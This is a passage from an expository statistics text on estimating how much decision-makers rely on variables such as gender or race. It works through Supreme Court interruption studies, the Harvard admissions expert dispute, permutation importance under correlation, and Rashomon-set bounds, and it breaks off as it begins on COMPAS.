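The researchers can fix this by asking the school how many applicants had each combination of race, sex and score, which gives p(x) directly. Without those counts, they would have to allow for the possibility that all 1,687 missing students had the same combination. For a combination with 500 replies, p(x) could then be as low as 23% (500 out of 2,187), and the limits would be too wide to be of much use.

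### Interruptions at the Supreme Court

Vebman's main application is to oral arguments at the US Supreme Court, where the Justices may interrupt lawyers (advocates) at any time. It responds to *Let Me Just Interrupt You* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which measured how much more often Justices interrupt women than men.

Both studies use transcripts of arguments since 1982. They divide each argument into exchanges of at least four turns between one Justice and one advocate. D is the number of times the Justice interrupts per 1,000 words the advocate speaks.

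Cai and colleagues compared each Justice's average interruption rate for female and male advocates. Averaged over 15 Justices, women faced 0.90 more interruptions per 1,000 words than men. The average is 0.89 in the journal version (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The largest gaps for individual Justices ranged from 1.65 for Scalia to 2.18 for O'Connor.

Vebman fitted a separate linear model for each of 21 Justices. Each model predicts the interruption rate from the advocate's gender, experience (how many arguments they have made before the Court) and alignment (whether the Justice eventually voted for their side). Some rates were extreme. One woman's record included two exchanges with Roberts at 500 interruptions per 1,000 words, or one for every two words she spoke. Vebman therefore used Huber regression, which gives less weight to exchanges far from the model's predictions.

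Vebman's gender gaps average 0.68 for the 15 Justices in the earlier study, about a quarter less than Cai and colleagues' figure. O'Connor's gap fell to 1.34 and Scalia's to 1.24. The drop came mostly from the Huber method rather than the added variables, since ordinary regressions with the same variables often gave larger gaps than the simple comparison of averages. Ten Justices interrupted women significantly more often than men, and one, Powell, interrupted them significantly less often.

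Vebman then scrambled each variable, measured the loss again and subtracted the baseline loss. On this measure, 11 Justices relied most on gender, seven on alignment and three on experience. Thomas had the highest value for gender, 6.19, but Vebman considers it unreliable because Thomas hardly ever interrupts. Brennan, Roberts and Scalia had the next highest values. Of the Justices then on the Court, only Roberts and Thomas relied most on gender. Because all the values are on the same scale, they can also be compared across both variables and Justices. For example, Sotomayor relied more on alignment (1.13) than Roberts did on gender (1.03).

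| Justice | Reliance on gender | Reliance on experience | Reliance on alignment | Gender coefficient | Half the squared gender coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan | 2.02 | −0.01 | 0.83 | 2.07 | 2.14 |
| Roberts | 1.03 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 1.23 | 0.76 |
| Scalia | 0.72 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 1.24 | 0.77 |
| Kavanaugh | 0.19 | 1.17 | 0.92 | −0.34 | 0.06 |
| Kagan | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.34 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
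| Sotomayor | −0.002 | 0.02 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Marshall | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

### Values that are too low or too high

Several values in the table are negative, although r can't be less than b under squared loss when f is the true average decision. Vebman attributes the negative values to errors in the fitted models.

Other reported values are too high. If a linear rule is correct, the earlier formula 2β²Var(X) limits reliance on a yes/no variable to β²/2, because the variance is at most 0.25. For Roberts and gender, that maximum is 0.76, but the reported value is 1.03. The true maximum is even lower. According to Cai and colleagues, women made only about 12% of arguments in recent years, so the variance is 0.12 × 0.88 and the maximum is 0.32.

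The problem extends beyond Roberts. Half of Vebman's 42 values for gender and alignment are impossible under a correct linear rule, because eight are negative and 13 are above β²/2.

Fisher and colleagues' formula for linear models shows where these values come from. Let e be the model's error, the actual interruption rate minus the predicted one. The formula can then be written as

r − b = 2β²Var(X) + 2β Cov(e, X)

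The first term is the mean squared change in the model's output. The second should be zero, because a good model's errors are unrelated to X. Ordinary least squares makes it exactly zero in the data used for fitting, but Huber regression doesn't. Vebman's models were fitted with Huber regression, which gave little weight to the extreme exchanges, but the squared loss then gave them full weight.

If Roberts had about 4,600 exchanges, the average per Justice in the 2007 to 2019 part of Cai and colleagues' 2023 data, each of the two exchanges at 500 interruptions per 1,000 words would add about 0.23 to the estimate of reliance on gender. Together they would account for nearly half of the reported 1.03.

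A value above the ceiling means the errors tend in the same direction as the coefficient, so the model understates the average gap. A negative value means they tend in the opposite direction, strongly enough to reverse the gap. Marshall's coefficient indicates that women faced more interruptions, but Vebman notes that ordinary least squares gives the opposite sign, so the reliance value is negative.

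Kagan's value is harder to explain. It is ten times the ceiling. The formula implies that Kagan interrupted women at least 1.6 times more per 1,000 words on average, but Cai and colleagues found that Kagan interrupted men slightly more often. The two studies may have used different exchanges, or there may be a mistake in the calculation.

The simplest fix is to use the same loss for fitting and scoring. An investigator who wants squared loss should deal with the extreme rates first, then fit by least squares. The 2025 version of Cai and colleagues' study includes only exchanges in which the advocate speaks at least 20 words, which would exclude most of the extreme rates. Another option is to make each of the advocate's turns a case and let D be 1 if the Justice interrupted it, so that no single case could dominate the result.

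Even after these repairs, sampling error will sometimes make an estimate on held-back cases slightly negative when true reliance is near zero. A ranking should treat such estimates as zero. Least squares estimates computed on the fitting data can't be negative, so chance alone makes a Justice who ignores gender appear to rely on it a little.

### What happens to the rankings

The first term of the formula can't be negative or exceed the ceiling, so applying it to Vebman's published coefficients gives a rough correction. If women made up 12% of each Justice's exchanges and half the exchanges were with aligned advocates, seven Justices would rely more on gender than on alignment, compared with 13 in Vebman's results. Roberts would drop from third to sixth in the ranking for gender. This correction isn't possible for experience because Vebman doesn't report how much experience varied.

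The reliance values also have no confidence intervals, although the coefficients do. Under a linear rule, reliance on gender is zero exactly when the gender coefficient is zero. For ten of the 21 Justices, the interval for that coefficient includes zero, so the data can't show that those Justices relied on gender at all. A ranking of these ten by reliance may reflect only chance.

There is also very little data on some Justices. Cai and colleagues left out anyone with 1,000 or fewer exchanges, which removed six of Vebman's 21 Justices, including Thomas and Brennan, who have the two highest values for gender. It also removed Kavanaugh, who has the highest value for experience and joined the Court only in 2018.

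A bootstrap should resample advocates, because an advocate's exchanges all share a gender and similar habits of speech. Only 551 of the 4,025 advocates in Cai and colleagues' data were women, and each Justice heard only some of them. Cai and colleagues resampled exchanges as if they were independent, so their margins are probably too small. Their 2023 paper gave the average gap as 0.90 ± 0.19, while the published version of *Let Me Just Interrupt You* gives 0.89 ± 0.36 as a 95% interval. All the margins in that comparison roughly doubled, which suggests that the earlier ones were standard errors.

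### What the variables measure

Alignment comes from the vote the Justice cast after the argument, so the Justice could not have used it when deciding whether to interrupt. The vote stands in for the Justice's leaning during the argument, which works only if the argument didn't change the Justice's mind. If an advocate handled a hostile exchange well and won the Justice's vote, Vebman's data would record the interruptions as aimed at an ally.

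Vebman cites judges, clerks and scholars who doubt that oral argument changes many decisions. But *Justice, Interrupted*, a 2017 article by Tonja Jacobi and Dylan Schweers, says that oral argument affects case outcomes, and Cai and colleagues cite evidence that it influences votes.

Cai and colleagues' own measure avoids the problem. It compares the advocate's side, liberal or conservative, with the Justice's average ideology over their career, so it doesn't depend on how the Justice voted in that case. The disagreement affects the values for alignment much more than those for gender, because Vebman found almost no correlation between the two variables (−0.004).

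The experience variable has a similar flaw. Vebman defines it as the number of arguments since 1982 in which the advocate appears. Taken literally, this definition includes later arguments, so a lawyer making the first of 30 appearances would count as highly experienced. Counting only earlier appearances would fix this.

Neither study accounts for the date of the argument. Interruptions rose sharply in the mid-1990s, and Cai and colleagues report that the lowest yearly rate after the 1994 term was higher than the rate in any earlier year of their data. The share of female advocates also grew slightly between the 1980s and about 2000. For a Justice who served through both periods, some of the gap between women and men may therefore come from the rise in interruptions over time. This applies to O'Connor, Scalia and Kennedy, who have three of the four largest gaps in Cai and colleagues' study.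 Adding the year to W would show how much of the gap remains.

The gender gap in interruptions also depends on the topic of the case. Cai and colleagues found that in cases about sex discrimination, abortion or privacy, men were interrupted 12.5 times per 1,000 words and women 10.8 times. In all other cases, men were interrupted 10.9 times and women 12.4 times. They excluded the cases about sex discrimination, abortion or privacy, which made up about 2.4% of exchanges, from their main analysis. Vebman's model has a single coefficient for gender, so it can't represent an effect that reverses between topics. These cases are too few to change the results much, but in a court that heard more of them, a linear surrogate could miss a large part of the Justices' reliance on gender.

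The recorded decision, whether a Justice interrupts, needs a clearer definition. Vebman illustrates the data with an exchange in which Roberts is said to interrupt an advocate twice. Only one of the advocate's turns ends with the dash that marks an interruption. The other dash ends one of Roberts's turns, which the advocate had cut off. If the software counted dashes the same way, it recorded some advocates' interruptions as interruptions by Justices.

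Roberts also apologized in that exchange and told the advocate to continue. For *Pardon the Interruption* (2020), an annotator with legal experience rated changes of speaker at the Court on a scale from cooperative to competitive. Models trained on those ratings predicted them with moderate success. An investigator studying whether Justices silence women more than men could use such ratings to count only competitive interruptions.

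Vebman also misreports the size of the data, giving the number of exchanges as 677,294. At four or more turns each, these would contain at least 2.7 million turns, but Cai and colleagues count only 776,193 turns and 64,164 valid exchanges in the same period. Vebman's figure is probably a count of turns. The analysis itself seems to have used exchanges of more than one turn. Advocates finish about three-quarters of their turns without interruption, so the median interruption rate would be zero if each case were a single turn, but Vebman reports 6.8.

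## Handling correlated and unrecorded variables

Records of past decisions cover only the cases that came up, so scrambling a variable can force a surrogate model to extrapolate. They also include only the details that someone wrote down, so the surrogate can attribute the effect of an unrecorded variable to a recorded one.

### Predictions for impossible cases

Suppose a model uses both sex and pregnancy. Hooker and Mentch point out that scrambling the pregnancy values would produce as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The prediction for a pregnant man then depends on how that type of model extrapolates.

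Their finding that scrambling overrates correlated variables comes from a test in which they knew the true rule:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Every variable is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the coefficients give the correct ranking. The variables are independent, except that x1 and x2 may be correlated. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 cases at a time, fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network, and scrambled each variable to measure its importance. When x1 and x2 were independent, this gave the correct ranking for all three models. When their correlation was 0.9, the ranking was still correct for the linear model, but the rankings for the forest and the network put x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one.

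In a variant of the test, x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8 and should have ranked below x3, x4 and x5. Increasing the sample size corrected the ranking when x1 and x2 were weakly correlated, but when the correlation was strong, they still ranked too high at 5,000 cases.

In a simpler example, y depends only on x1, and x2 is irrelevant but strongly correlated with x1. The real cases lie near a diagonal line, from low values of both variables to high values of both. Each tree in a forest divides the cases into boxes and predicts the average y of the real cases in a box. Scrambling x2 can create a case with a low x1 and a high x2, where there are almost no real cases. Any box that covers this corner must also include real cases from one end of the diagonal. Some trees use cases from the low end, which gives about the right prediction, and others use cases from the high end, which doesn't. The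 forest's prediction in the corner therefore changes with x2, so x2 appears to matter.

Neural networks fail in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data like these and found that their predictions varied much more away from the diagonal. This variation also looks like reliance. Hooker, Mentch and Siyu Zhou published an expanded version of the work, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, in 2021.

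The severity of the problem depends on the surrogate. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-variable test, scrambling inflated the measured importance of the correlated pair only in the forest. Their neural network explained 99% of the variation in new data, compared with 85% for the forest, and seems to have learned the rule well enough to extrapolate it.

On a standard data set of Boston house prices, the forest was the least affected of the models tested, and a linear regression with interaction terms was the most affected. Scrambling one variable, ZN, raised the regression's squared error by about 220, equivalent to moving a typical prediction by $15,000 when the average home was worth $22,500. To calculate Shapley values for one house worth $8,800, the standard software used predictions as low as minus $1 million. A forest can't predict a price outside the observed range, because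 it averages observed prices.

None of this arises when the investigator can put the altered case to the decision-maker, as in the experiments described earlier.

### Keeping scrambled cases realistic

The usual remedies replace X only with values that are plausible given the other variables. Suppose X is the number of years a loan applicant has spent in their current job. If one applicant is 24 with 2 years in their job and another is 60 with 25 years in theirs, ordinary scrambling could give the 24-year-old 25 years in the job.

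**Matching**, or conditional scrambling, swaps a variable's values only among applicants who match on other variables, here age. It works well when there are few variables to match on. With five variables that take ten values each, there are 100,000 possible groups, so most of 10,000 applicants would have nobody to swap with. Using wider groups, such as everyone aged 20 to 60, again produces impossible combinations of values.

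**Scrambling residuals** doesn't require exact matches. The investigator predicts X from the other variables, shuffles the prediction errors (residuals) among the applicants, and adds each shuffled error to the new applicant's prediction. Suppose X is years in the current job, and applicants have on average spent (age − 20)/4 years in theirs. A 24-year-old with 2 years in the job has a prediction of 1 and a residual of 1, while a 60-year-old with 25 years has a prediction of 10 and a residual of 15. If they swap residuals, the 60-year-old gets a believable 11 years, but the 24-year-old gets 16 and would have started the job at age 8. The method fails here because job lengths vary much more among older people.

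**The Gaussian transformation** of Borgonovo and colleagues applies the same idea to ranks:

1. Convert every value of every variable to its percentile, and then to the point at that percentile on a standard normal curve. The median becomes 0 and the 84th percentile becomes 1.
2. Predict the normal score of X from the normal scores of the other variables.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them to the predicted scores.
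4. Convert each new score back to the value of X at that percentile.

Suppose 25 years in a job has a score of 2.0, and the predicted scores are 0.8 for the 60-year-old and −0.9 for the 24-year-old. The 60-year-old's residual is 1.2. Adding it to the 24-year-old's predicted score gives a new score of 0.3, which is the 62nd percentile. If that corresponds to 6 years, the 24-year-old has been in the job since turning 18, which is possible.

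The new value always lies within the range of real values. Borgonovo and colleagues also prove that the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones if the variables have a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores follow a multivariate normal distribution. A Gaussian copula is a poor description of yes/no variables and strict rules, such as a minimum retirement age, which are a common source of impossible combinations.

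**Knockoffs** are artificial copies of the recorded variables, which the investigator generates without looking at the decisions. Exchanging any variable with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the variables and copies unchanged. Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs to select relevant variables while limiting the share of false discoveries. A knockoff of X always forms a realistic combination with the other variables, so an investigator can use it as the replacement value. Generating one requires a good model of how all the variables vary together. A knockoff can also resemble the value it replaces so closely that the replacement removes too little information. Borgonovo and colleagues generate knockoffs from the normal scores.

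In the ten-variable test with a correlation of 0.9, both of their methods gave nearly correct results for the linear model and the neural network, where the correct result is the value that conditional scrambling of the true rule would give. Their results for the forest varied more.

In the Boston regression, the figure for ZN dropped from 220 to 0.72 with scrambled residuals, but only to 54 with knockoffs. The two methods should agree in theory, so at least one of them is far off on these data.

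### The cost of staying realistic

These restricted forms of scrambling measure only the information unique to X, which is the weakness described earlier. In the ten-variable test, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 cuts the correct conditional value for x1 from 0.167 to 0.033, even though the rule hasn't changed. The value for x7 is 0.044, so restricted scrambling ranks x7 above x1, although a change in x1 moves the output twice as far.

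Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect and found it in all the alternatives they tried, including scrambling a variable and then refitting the model. For someone studying reliance, the right value for x1 is still 0.167, which ordinary scrambling of the linear model recovers. Borgonovo and colleagues count that value as an error because they are measuring unique information.

A large gap between the restricted and unrestricted figures is hard to interpret. Hooker and Mentch analysed hourly bike rentals and found that temperature ranked high in importance when they scrambled it, but low when they also refitted the model. They attribute such differences to extrapolation. But the same gap would appear if the model used temperature heavily and other variables could have replaced it.

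Testing correlated variables as a group helps, as with the nurse's two thermometers. To measure reliance on income and savings, an investigator could keep the surrogate fixed and give each applicant the income and savings of one other applicant. The two values are then plausible together, though they may still be implausible for the applicant's age or occupation. The result shows how much the officer relies on income and savings combined, but not how much on each.

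### Choosing which variables to hold fixed

Realistic cases don't solve the problem of missing information. The economist David Card gives the example of a firm whose younger employees suspect that it underpays them because of their age. The firm's pay guidelines reward education and experience. An analysis that holds education fixed but leaves out experience will attribute pay differences caused by experience to age.

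The size of the error is easy to work out in a linear model:

error = effect of the missing variable × difference in its average between the groups

If each year of experience adds $1,000 to pay, and older employees have 10 more years of experience than younger ones with the same education, an analysis that omits experience overstates the effect of age on pay by $10,000.

Although this suggests holding as many variables as possible fixed, doing so can hide bias that some of those variables carry. Suppose the firm sets pay from managers' performance ratings, and the managers mark young employees down. Holding the ratings fixed makes the effect of age disappear. This correctly shows that the payroll office, which looks only at ratings, doesn't use age, but it misses the firm's bias, which entered through the ratings.

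Holding a biased rating fixed can even reverse the result. If managers mark young employees down, a young employee with a rating of 4 is probably a better worker than an older one with the same rating. A payroll office that also sees unrecorded evidence of good work would pay the young employee more, and the analysis would show a preference for the young.

The ratings also contain real information about performance. If we leave them out and the groups differ in performance, that difference will look like bias. We can't tell from the records alone how much of a rating reflects performance and how much reflects bias.

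### The Harvard admissions case

This problem was central to a lawsuit that Students for Fair Admissions brought against Harvard in 2014, accusing it of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard had to hand over data on six years of applications. The economist Peter Arcidiacono analysed the data for the plaintiff, and Card did so for Harvard.

Harvard's admissions officers rate applicants on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities, with 1 as the best score, and also give an overall rating. The personal rating covers qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness.

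Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, set out the plaintiff's side of the analysis. They excluded recruited athletes, the children of alumni, faculty and staff, and applicants with connections to donors. Among the remaining applicants, Harvard admitted 5.1% of Asian Americans and 4.9% of white applicants. They then fitted a logit model, in which each variable raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds of admission, and added variables in stages:

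| Variables held fixed | Coefficient for Asian American | Odds compared with a similar white applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.06 | 6% higher |
| Also academic record | −0.43 | 35% lower |
| Also interactions of race and sex with other variables | −0.57 | 43% lower |
| Also school and neighbourhood | −0.38 | 31% lower |
| Also all ratings except personal and overall | −0.47 | 37% lower |
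| Also personal rating | −0.33 | 28% lower |

From the third row on, the coefficient applies to men whom Harvard had not marked as economically disadvantaged. The penalty for women was about half as large.

The sign changes in the second row because Asian American applicants had stronger academic records, so similar admission rates hid a disadvantage. Holding more variables fixed therefore doesn't always shrink an estimate of discrimination.

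Arcidiacono and colleagues prefer the model in the fifth row. It implies that being Asian American lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.02 percentage points on average, from about 6.2% to 5.2%. Including the personal rating cuts the penalty to 0.54 points, which is still statistically significant.

Neither side reported reliance as r − b, but the published effects give a rough figure. The penalty was 6.2 percentage points for the tenth of Asian American applicants with the best chances, 2.5 points for the next tenth, and close to zero for the half with the lowest chances. The mean squared effect is therefore about 0.00045, over four times the square of the average effect. Asian Americans made up 41% of Asian American and white applicants combined, so r − b is about 0.0002 if white applicants would face similar effects.

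Card (2018), in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*, estimated an average penalty of 0.05 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The estimate was slightly positive in three of the six years and slightly negative in the other three. Card also changed Arcidiacono's model step by step to find the source of their disagreement. Restoring the excluded applicants reduced the penalty by 20%. Also adding the personal rating, parents' occupations, intended careers and staff interviews, and fitting each year separately, brought the total reduction to 92%.

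The disagreement about excluded applicants is partly about which cases to average over. Card argues that the same committee judges everyone, and estimates that Asian American children of alumni did about 3 points better than similar white ones. Arcidiacono and colleagues answer that Harvard gives the excluded groups special treatment and that over 97% of Asian American applicants don't belong to them. When they added all the excluded groups except athletes to their model, the penalty for the other applicants fell only from about 1.0 to 0.9 points.

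In his rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Arcidiacono also criticised Card for leaving out interactions between variables. But the personal rating seems to have mattered most. According to Arcidiacono and colleagues, removing only that rating and keeping all of Card's other choices produces a significant penalty.

### The dispute over the personal rating

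In Arcidiacono and colleagues' data, 21% of white applicants and 18% of Asian American applicants had a personal rating of 2 or better. Among applicants in the top tenth by grades and test scores, 30% of white applicants, 22% of Asian Americans and 47% of African Americans had such a rating.

Arcidiacono and colleagues conclude that race influenced Harvard's personal rating. Asian American applicants were stronger on the recorded variables associated with high personal ratings but received lower ones. Racial groups ranked in the same order on the personal rating as on the overall rating, in which Harvard acknowledged considering race. A similar model for the University of North Carolina showed no difference between the personal ratings of Asian American and white applicants. Arcidiacono and colleagues add that accepting such a rating as a control would show institutions how to discriminate,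 by creating a rating that penalises the group they want to exclude.

Card replies that the personal rating reflects essays and recommendation letters that aren't in the database. The rating also predicts admission well, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit from 0 to 1) of 0.20 on its own, compared with 0.09 for the academic rating alone. Leaving out the personal rating therefore risks a large omitted-variable error.

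Card also accuses Arcidiacono of inconsistency. Asian Americans received higher academic and extracurricular ratings than the recorded variables could explain. Arcidiacono attributed this to unrecorded strengths and counted only the unexplained gap in the personal rating as bias.

Arcidiacono argues that a group with stronger recorded qualities probably has stronger unrecorded ones too, so a lower rating for that group is more suspicious than a higher one. This is reasonable only if the recorded and unrecorded qualities are similar in kind. Card objects that test scores reveal little about a personal essay. Controlling for school background and the ratings from teachers, counsellors and alumni interviewers reduced the unexplained gap in personal ratings by nearly 30%, and Card expects that data on essays would reduce it further.

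Both experts then compared the groups on non-academic variables alone. With athletes and the other special groups included, 12% of white applicants and 8% of Asian Americans ranked in the top tenth. With the special groups excluded, the shares were 10.3% and 10.4%. The recorded data therefore give little reason to expect weaker personal qualities among Asian Americans outside the special groups.

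Two of Card's other arguments are less convincing. To allow for possible bias, Card replaced the personal, academic and extracurricular ratings with predictions that ignored race, and still found no significant penalty. But this corrects all three ratings at once, and removing an unexplained advantage from the academic and extracurricular ratings offsets the correction to the personal rating. The test therefore can't isolate the effect of bias in the personal rating.

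Card also found small positive effects for women and for applicants from California. Real discrimination need not appear across all large groups, though Card argues that it would. The employers who received fictitious applications treated a female name differently depending on the applicant's race, and Arcidiacono's model also finds a smaller penalty for women.

I think the experts' main estimates measure different things. Holding the personal rating fixed is appropriate for testing whether the committee treated applicants with the same rating differently. That estimate can't rule out bias in the admissions process as a whole, because the officers who wrote the ratings were part of that process. The estimate without the rating can't establish bias either, because it includes any real differences that officers found in the essays and letters.

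### How the courts treated the evidence

Before the trial, the judge noted in the *Students for Fair Admissions Opinion* (2018) that the expert reports raised "a plethora of conflicting opinions on key substantive issues". After a trial without a jury, the judge ruled for Harvard in 2019. The judge accepted that Asian Americans received lower personal ratings and that the evidence didn't fully explain why, but found no intentional discrimination. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020.

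The Supreme Court reversed the result in 2023. It held that Harvard's acknowledged use of race in admissions was unlawful, so it didn't need to decide which expert had the better model.

### How strong an unrecorded variable would have to be

An investigator can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unrecorded variable would have to be to explain the result. Arcidiacono and colleagues argue more informally that such a variable is unlikely, because their preferred model has a pseudo-R² of 0.56, far higher than in earlier studies of admissions. But a good fit doesn't rule one out, because few applicants get in, and a model can predict most decisions correctly while missing something that affects decisions about the strongest candidates.

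Their published coefficients allow a rough calculation. In a logit model, the formula from the pay example is approximately true for log-odds. Suppose the missing variable is a yes/no quality, such as an outstanding essay, and helps an applicant as much as an extracurricular rating of 2 instead of 3. In the preferred model that adds 1.99 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of admission by about seven. To remove the coefficient of −0.466, the quality would have to be more common among white applicants by

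0.466 / 1.99 = 0.23, or 23 percentage points

among applicants who match on everything else in the model. For comparison, the largest gap in favour of white applicants on any of Harvard's ratings is 8 points, for the athletic rating. In the top academic tenth, the gap in personal ratings is 7 points. These comparisons don't hold all the other variables fixed, but they suggest that a single missing quality is unlikely to account for the whole penalty for these men.

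The other estimates are easier to overturn. For women who aren't disadvantaged, the coefficient is −0.237, and a gap of 12 points would reduce it to zero. In the model that includes the personal rating, the coefficient for men is −0.330 and an extracurricular rating of 2 adds 1.81, so a gap of 18 points would reduce the coefficient to zero. A gap of about 10 points would make it statistically insignificant.

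Several missing variables could also act together. Card cites a method by the economist Emily Oster that compares how far an estimate moves when the analyst adds recorded variables with how much those variables improve the fit. The method assumes that the missing variables would behave like the added ones. Oster designed it for linear models, so it is only a rough guide here.

Adding the personal rating moved the coefficient for Asian American applicants from −0.466 to −0.330 and raised the pseudo-R² from 0.556 to 0.604. If further variables shrank the coefficient at the same rate per unit of pseudo-R², it would reach zero at a pseudo-R² of about 0.72. Essays, letters and interviews could plausibly supply that much information. But if part of the change came from officers' bias against Asian Americans, the calculation overstates how easily unrecorded variables could explain the penalty.

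Adding the other ratings had the opposite effect, moving the coefficient away from zero, from −0.378 to −0.466, and raising the pseudo-R² from 0.283 to 0.556. If the missing variables resemble those ratings, recording them would increase the estimated penalty.

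## Bounding reliance when many models fit the decisions equally well

Even with complete records, an estimate of reliance depends on which surrogate model the investigator fits, because two surrogates can predict the same decisions about equally well while using different variables.

### Different models with nearly the same accuracy

Take the bank that scores applicants on half their income plus half their savings. The two variables have a correlation of 0.9, and the scores include noise with a variance of 1. The best surrogate copies the bank's weights and has a squared error of 1. Here it is with three other linear models:

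| Surrogate | Squared error | Reliance on income (r − b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × income + 0.5 × savings | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 × savings | 1.05 | 0 |
| 0.95 × income | 1.05 | 1.81 |
| 1.2 × income − 0.2 × savings | 1.10 | 2.71 |

An analyst who likes short formulas could reasonably choose the second or third model, because dropping a variable raises the error by only 5%. The second model implies that the bank ignores income, and the third implies that the bank relies on income more than three times as much as it does.

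In 2001 Breiman named the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked variables by how much worse decision trees became without each one. The ranking from the single best tree often differed greatly from the ranking based on the best 10,000. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.71 on the diabetes data set, 0.02 on anneal and −0.22 on bank. The ranking from the best 100 trees was closer to the ranking from the best 10,000, with τ values of 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64.

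### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues avoid depending on one surrogate by measuring reliance across all the good ones. The investigator chooses a class of models, F, such as all linear models, a reference model to serve as a benchmark, and a tolerance, ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose average error is at most ε above the benchmark's:

R(ε) = { f in F : b(f) ≤ b(reference) + ε }

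Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance on X among these models. Fisher and colleagues measure reliance as the ratio r/b, but the definition works equally well with the difference r − b.

Suppose the class is all linear models and the reference is the bank's own rule. Reliance on income then ranges from about 0 to 2.7 with ε = 0.1, and from 0.17 to 1.01 with ε = 0.01. Collecting more applications would not narrow either range, because income and savings would still be close substitutes.

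If the lower end of a range is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the variable. If the upper end is low, no good model relies on it much. A range as wide as the bank's means the records are compatible with very different rules.

Separate ranges for income and savings would hide that no good model ignores both. *VAR* (2025), a paper on a tool for comparing such models, describes an earlier idea that reveals this. Each model is a dot on a chart, with one axis for its reliance on each variable. For the bank, the dots would run from high reliance on income and low reliance on savings to the reverse.

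### Computing the range

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside part of the data and use it to choose the model class, fit the reference model and set ε. Fisher and colleagues make ε 10% of the model's estimated error.
2. On the remaining data, calculate the reference model's error and add ε. This is the limit on b.
3. Find the lowest and highest reliance among models within the limit.
4. Repeat step 3 on several hundred bootstrap samples. The 2.5th percentile of the lowest values and the 97.5th percentile of the highest values form a 95% interval.

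Step 3 is difficult because most classes contain infinitely many models. Fisher and colleagues address this by minimizing a weighted sum of r and b over the whole class, which bounds the reliance of every good model at once.

The loan officer who approves 90% of northern applicants and 30% of southern ones shows how this works. The baseline loss is 0.15, so a 10% tolerance sets the limit at 0.165. Let the class contain every possible pair of approval rates. The pair with the lowest value of r + 2b is 80% and 40%, which gives 0.28 + 0.32 = 0.60. Every other pair has a total of at least 0.60, so any pair within the limit satisfies

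r − b ≥ 0.60 − 3b ≥ 0.60 − 3 × 0.165 = 0.105

The lowest reliance within the limit is 0.107, so this bound is nearly exact. Weights other than 2 give other bounds, and a binary search finds the tightest. To bound reliance from above, the investigator minimizes b minus a multiple of r. The highest reliance within the limit is 0.252, reached with approval rates of 100% and 16%. The officer's true reliance, 0.18, lies between 0.107 and 0.252.

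Finding the lower end is usually no harder than fitting a surrogate, because minimizing r + 2b amounts to fitting a model to a weighted mixture of real and scrambled cases. Finding the upper end is harder because the search has to reward models for predicting scrambled cases badly. Fisher and colleagues solve this problem for linear models and for kernel models, which predict from a case's similarity to a set of reference cases. In 2019 they described it as unsolved for neural networks.

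For some model classes, newer software can list the good models directly. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) saved 1,000 near-optimal models from a simulation with 1,000 variables, many highly correlated. Each model could use only ten variables. Variable 599 appeared where the researchers expected variable 600, but the two had similar importance across the saved models. An analyst with only the best model could have wrongly concluded that one mattered and the other did not.

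### When the range contains the truth

The range describes how much the models rely on X. To apply it to a decision-maker, Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one model in the Rashomon set relies on X as much as the decision-maker does. The decision-maker's own rule doesn't have to be in the model class.

This assumption can fail. Linear models with separate weights for sex and job can't represent the recruiter's preference for women at reception and men in the warehouse. If the class contains only such models, both bounds on reliance on sex are 0, although the recruiter relies on it heavily.

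Fisher and colleagues tested how far the class could depart from the truth before the method broke down. They generated cases from the rule

x1 + 2x2 − c(x1² + x2²) + noise

and fitted only linear models, so a larger c made the class more wrong. They drew samples of 400 or 800 cases and compared their intervals with ordinary bootstrap intervals, which refit one linear model to each resample. Both methods were meant to contain the true reliance at least 95% of the time.

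At c = 0.3, the ordinary intervals began to miss the target, while the Rashomon intervals still met it. At c = 0.4 and above, both methods missed it. The Rashomon intervals were more robust but typically two to four times as wide as the ordinary ones.

Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value. The failures occurred mostly because the key assumption did not hold, as no good linear model relied on the variable as much as the true rule did. Sampling error played a smaller part, since in every scenario at least 95.9% of the Rashomon intervals contained the range that Fisher and colleagues calculated from the full population.

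### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe, now equivant, produces two proprietary COMPAS reoffending scores, one for any new offence and another for violent offences. It uses a formula to calculate a raw score, then converts that to a number from 1 to 10. Here the score is the decision, D, and a later arrest is the outcome.

The controversy began when the news organization ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), which analyzed scores from Broward County, Florida. Race had a large coefficient in its regression, meaning that African-American defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants with similar criminal histories.

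ProPublica also found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to be labelled higher risk than white defendants who did not, a comparison it defends in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. That finding concerns outcomes, so it can't establish reliance on race. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) shows that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by the same standard.

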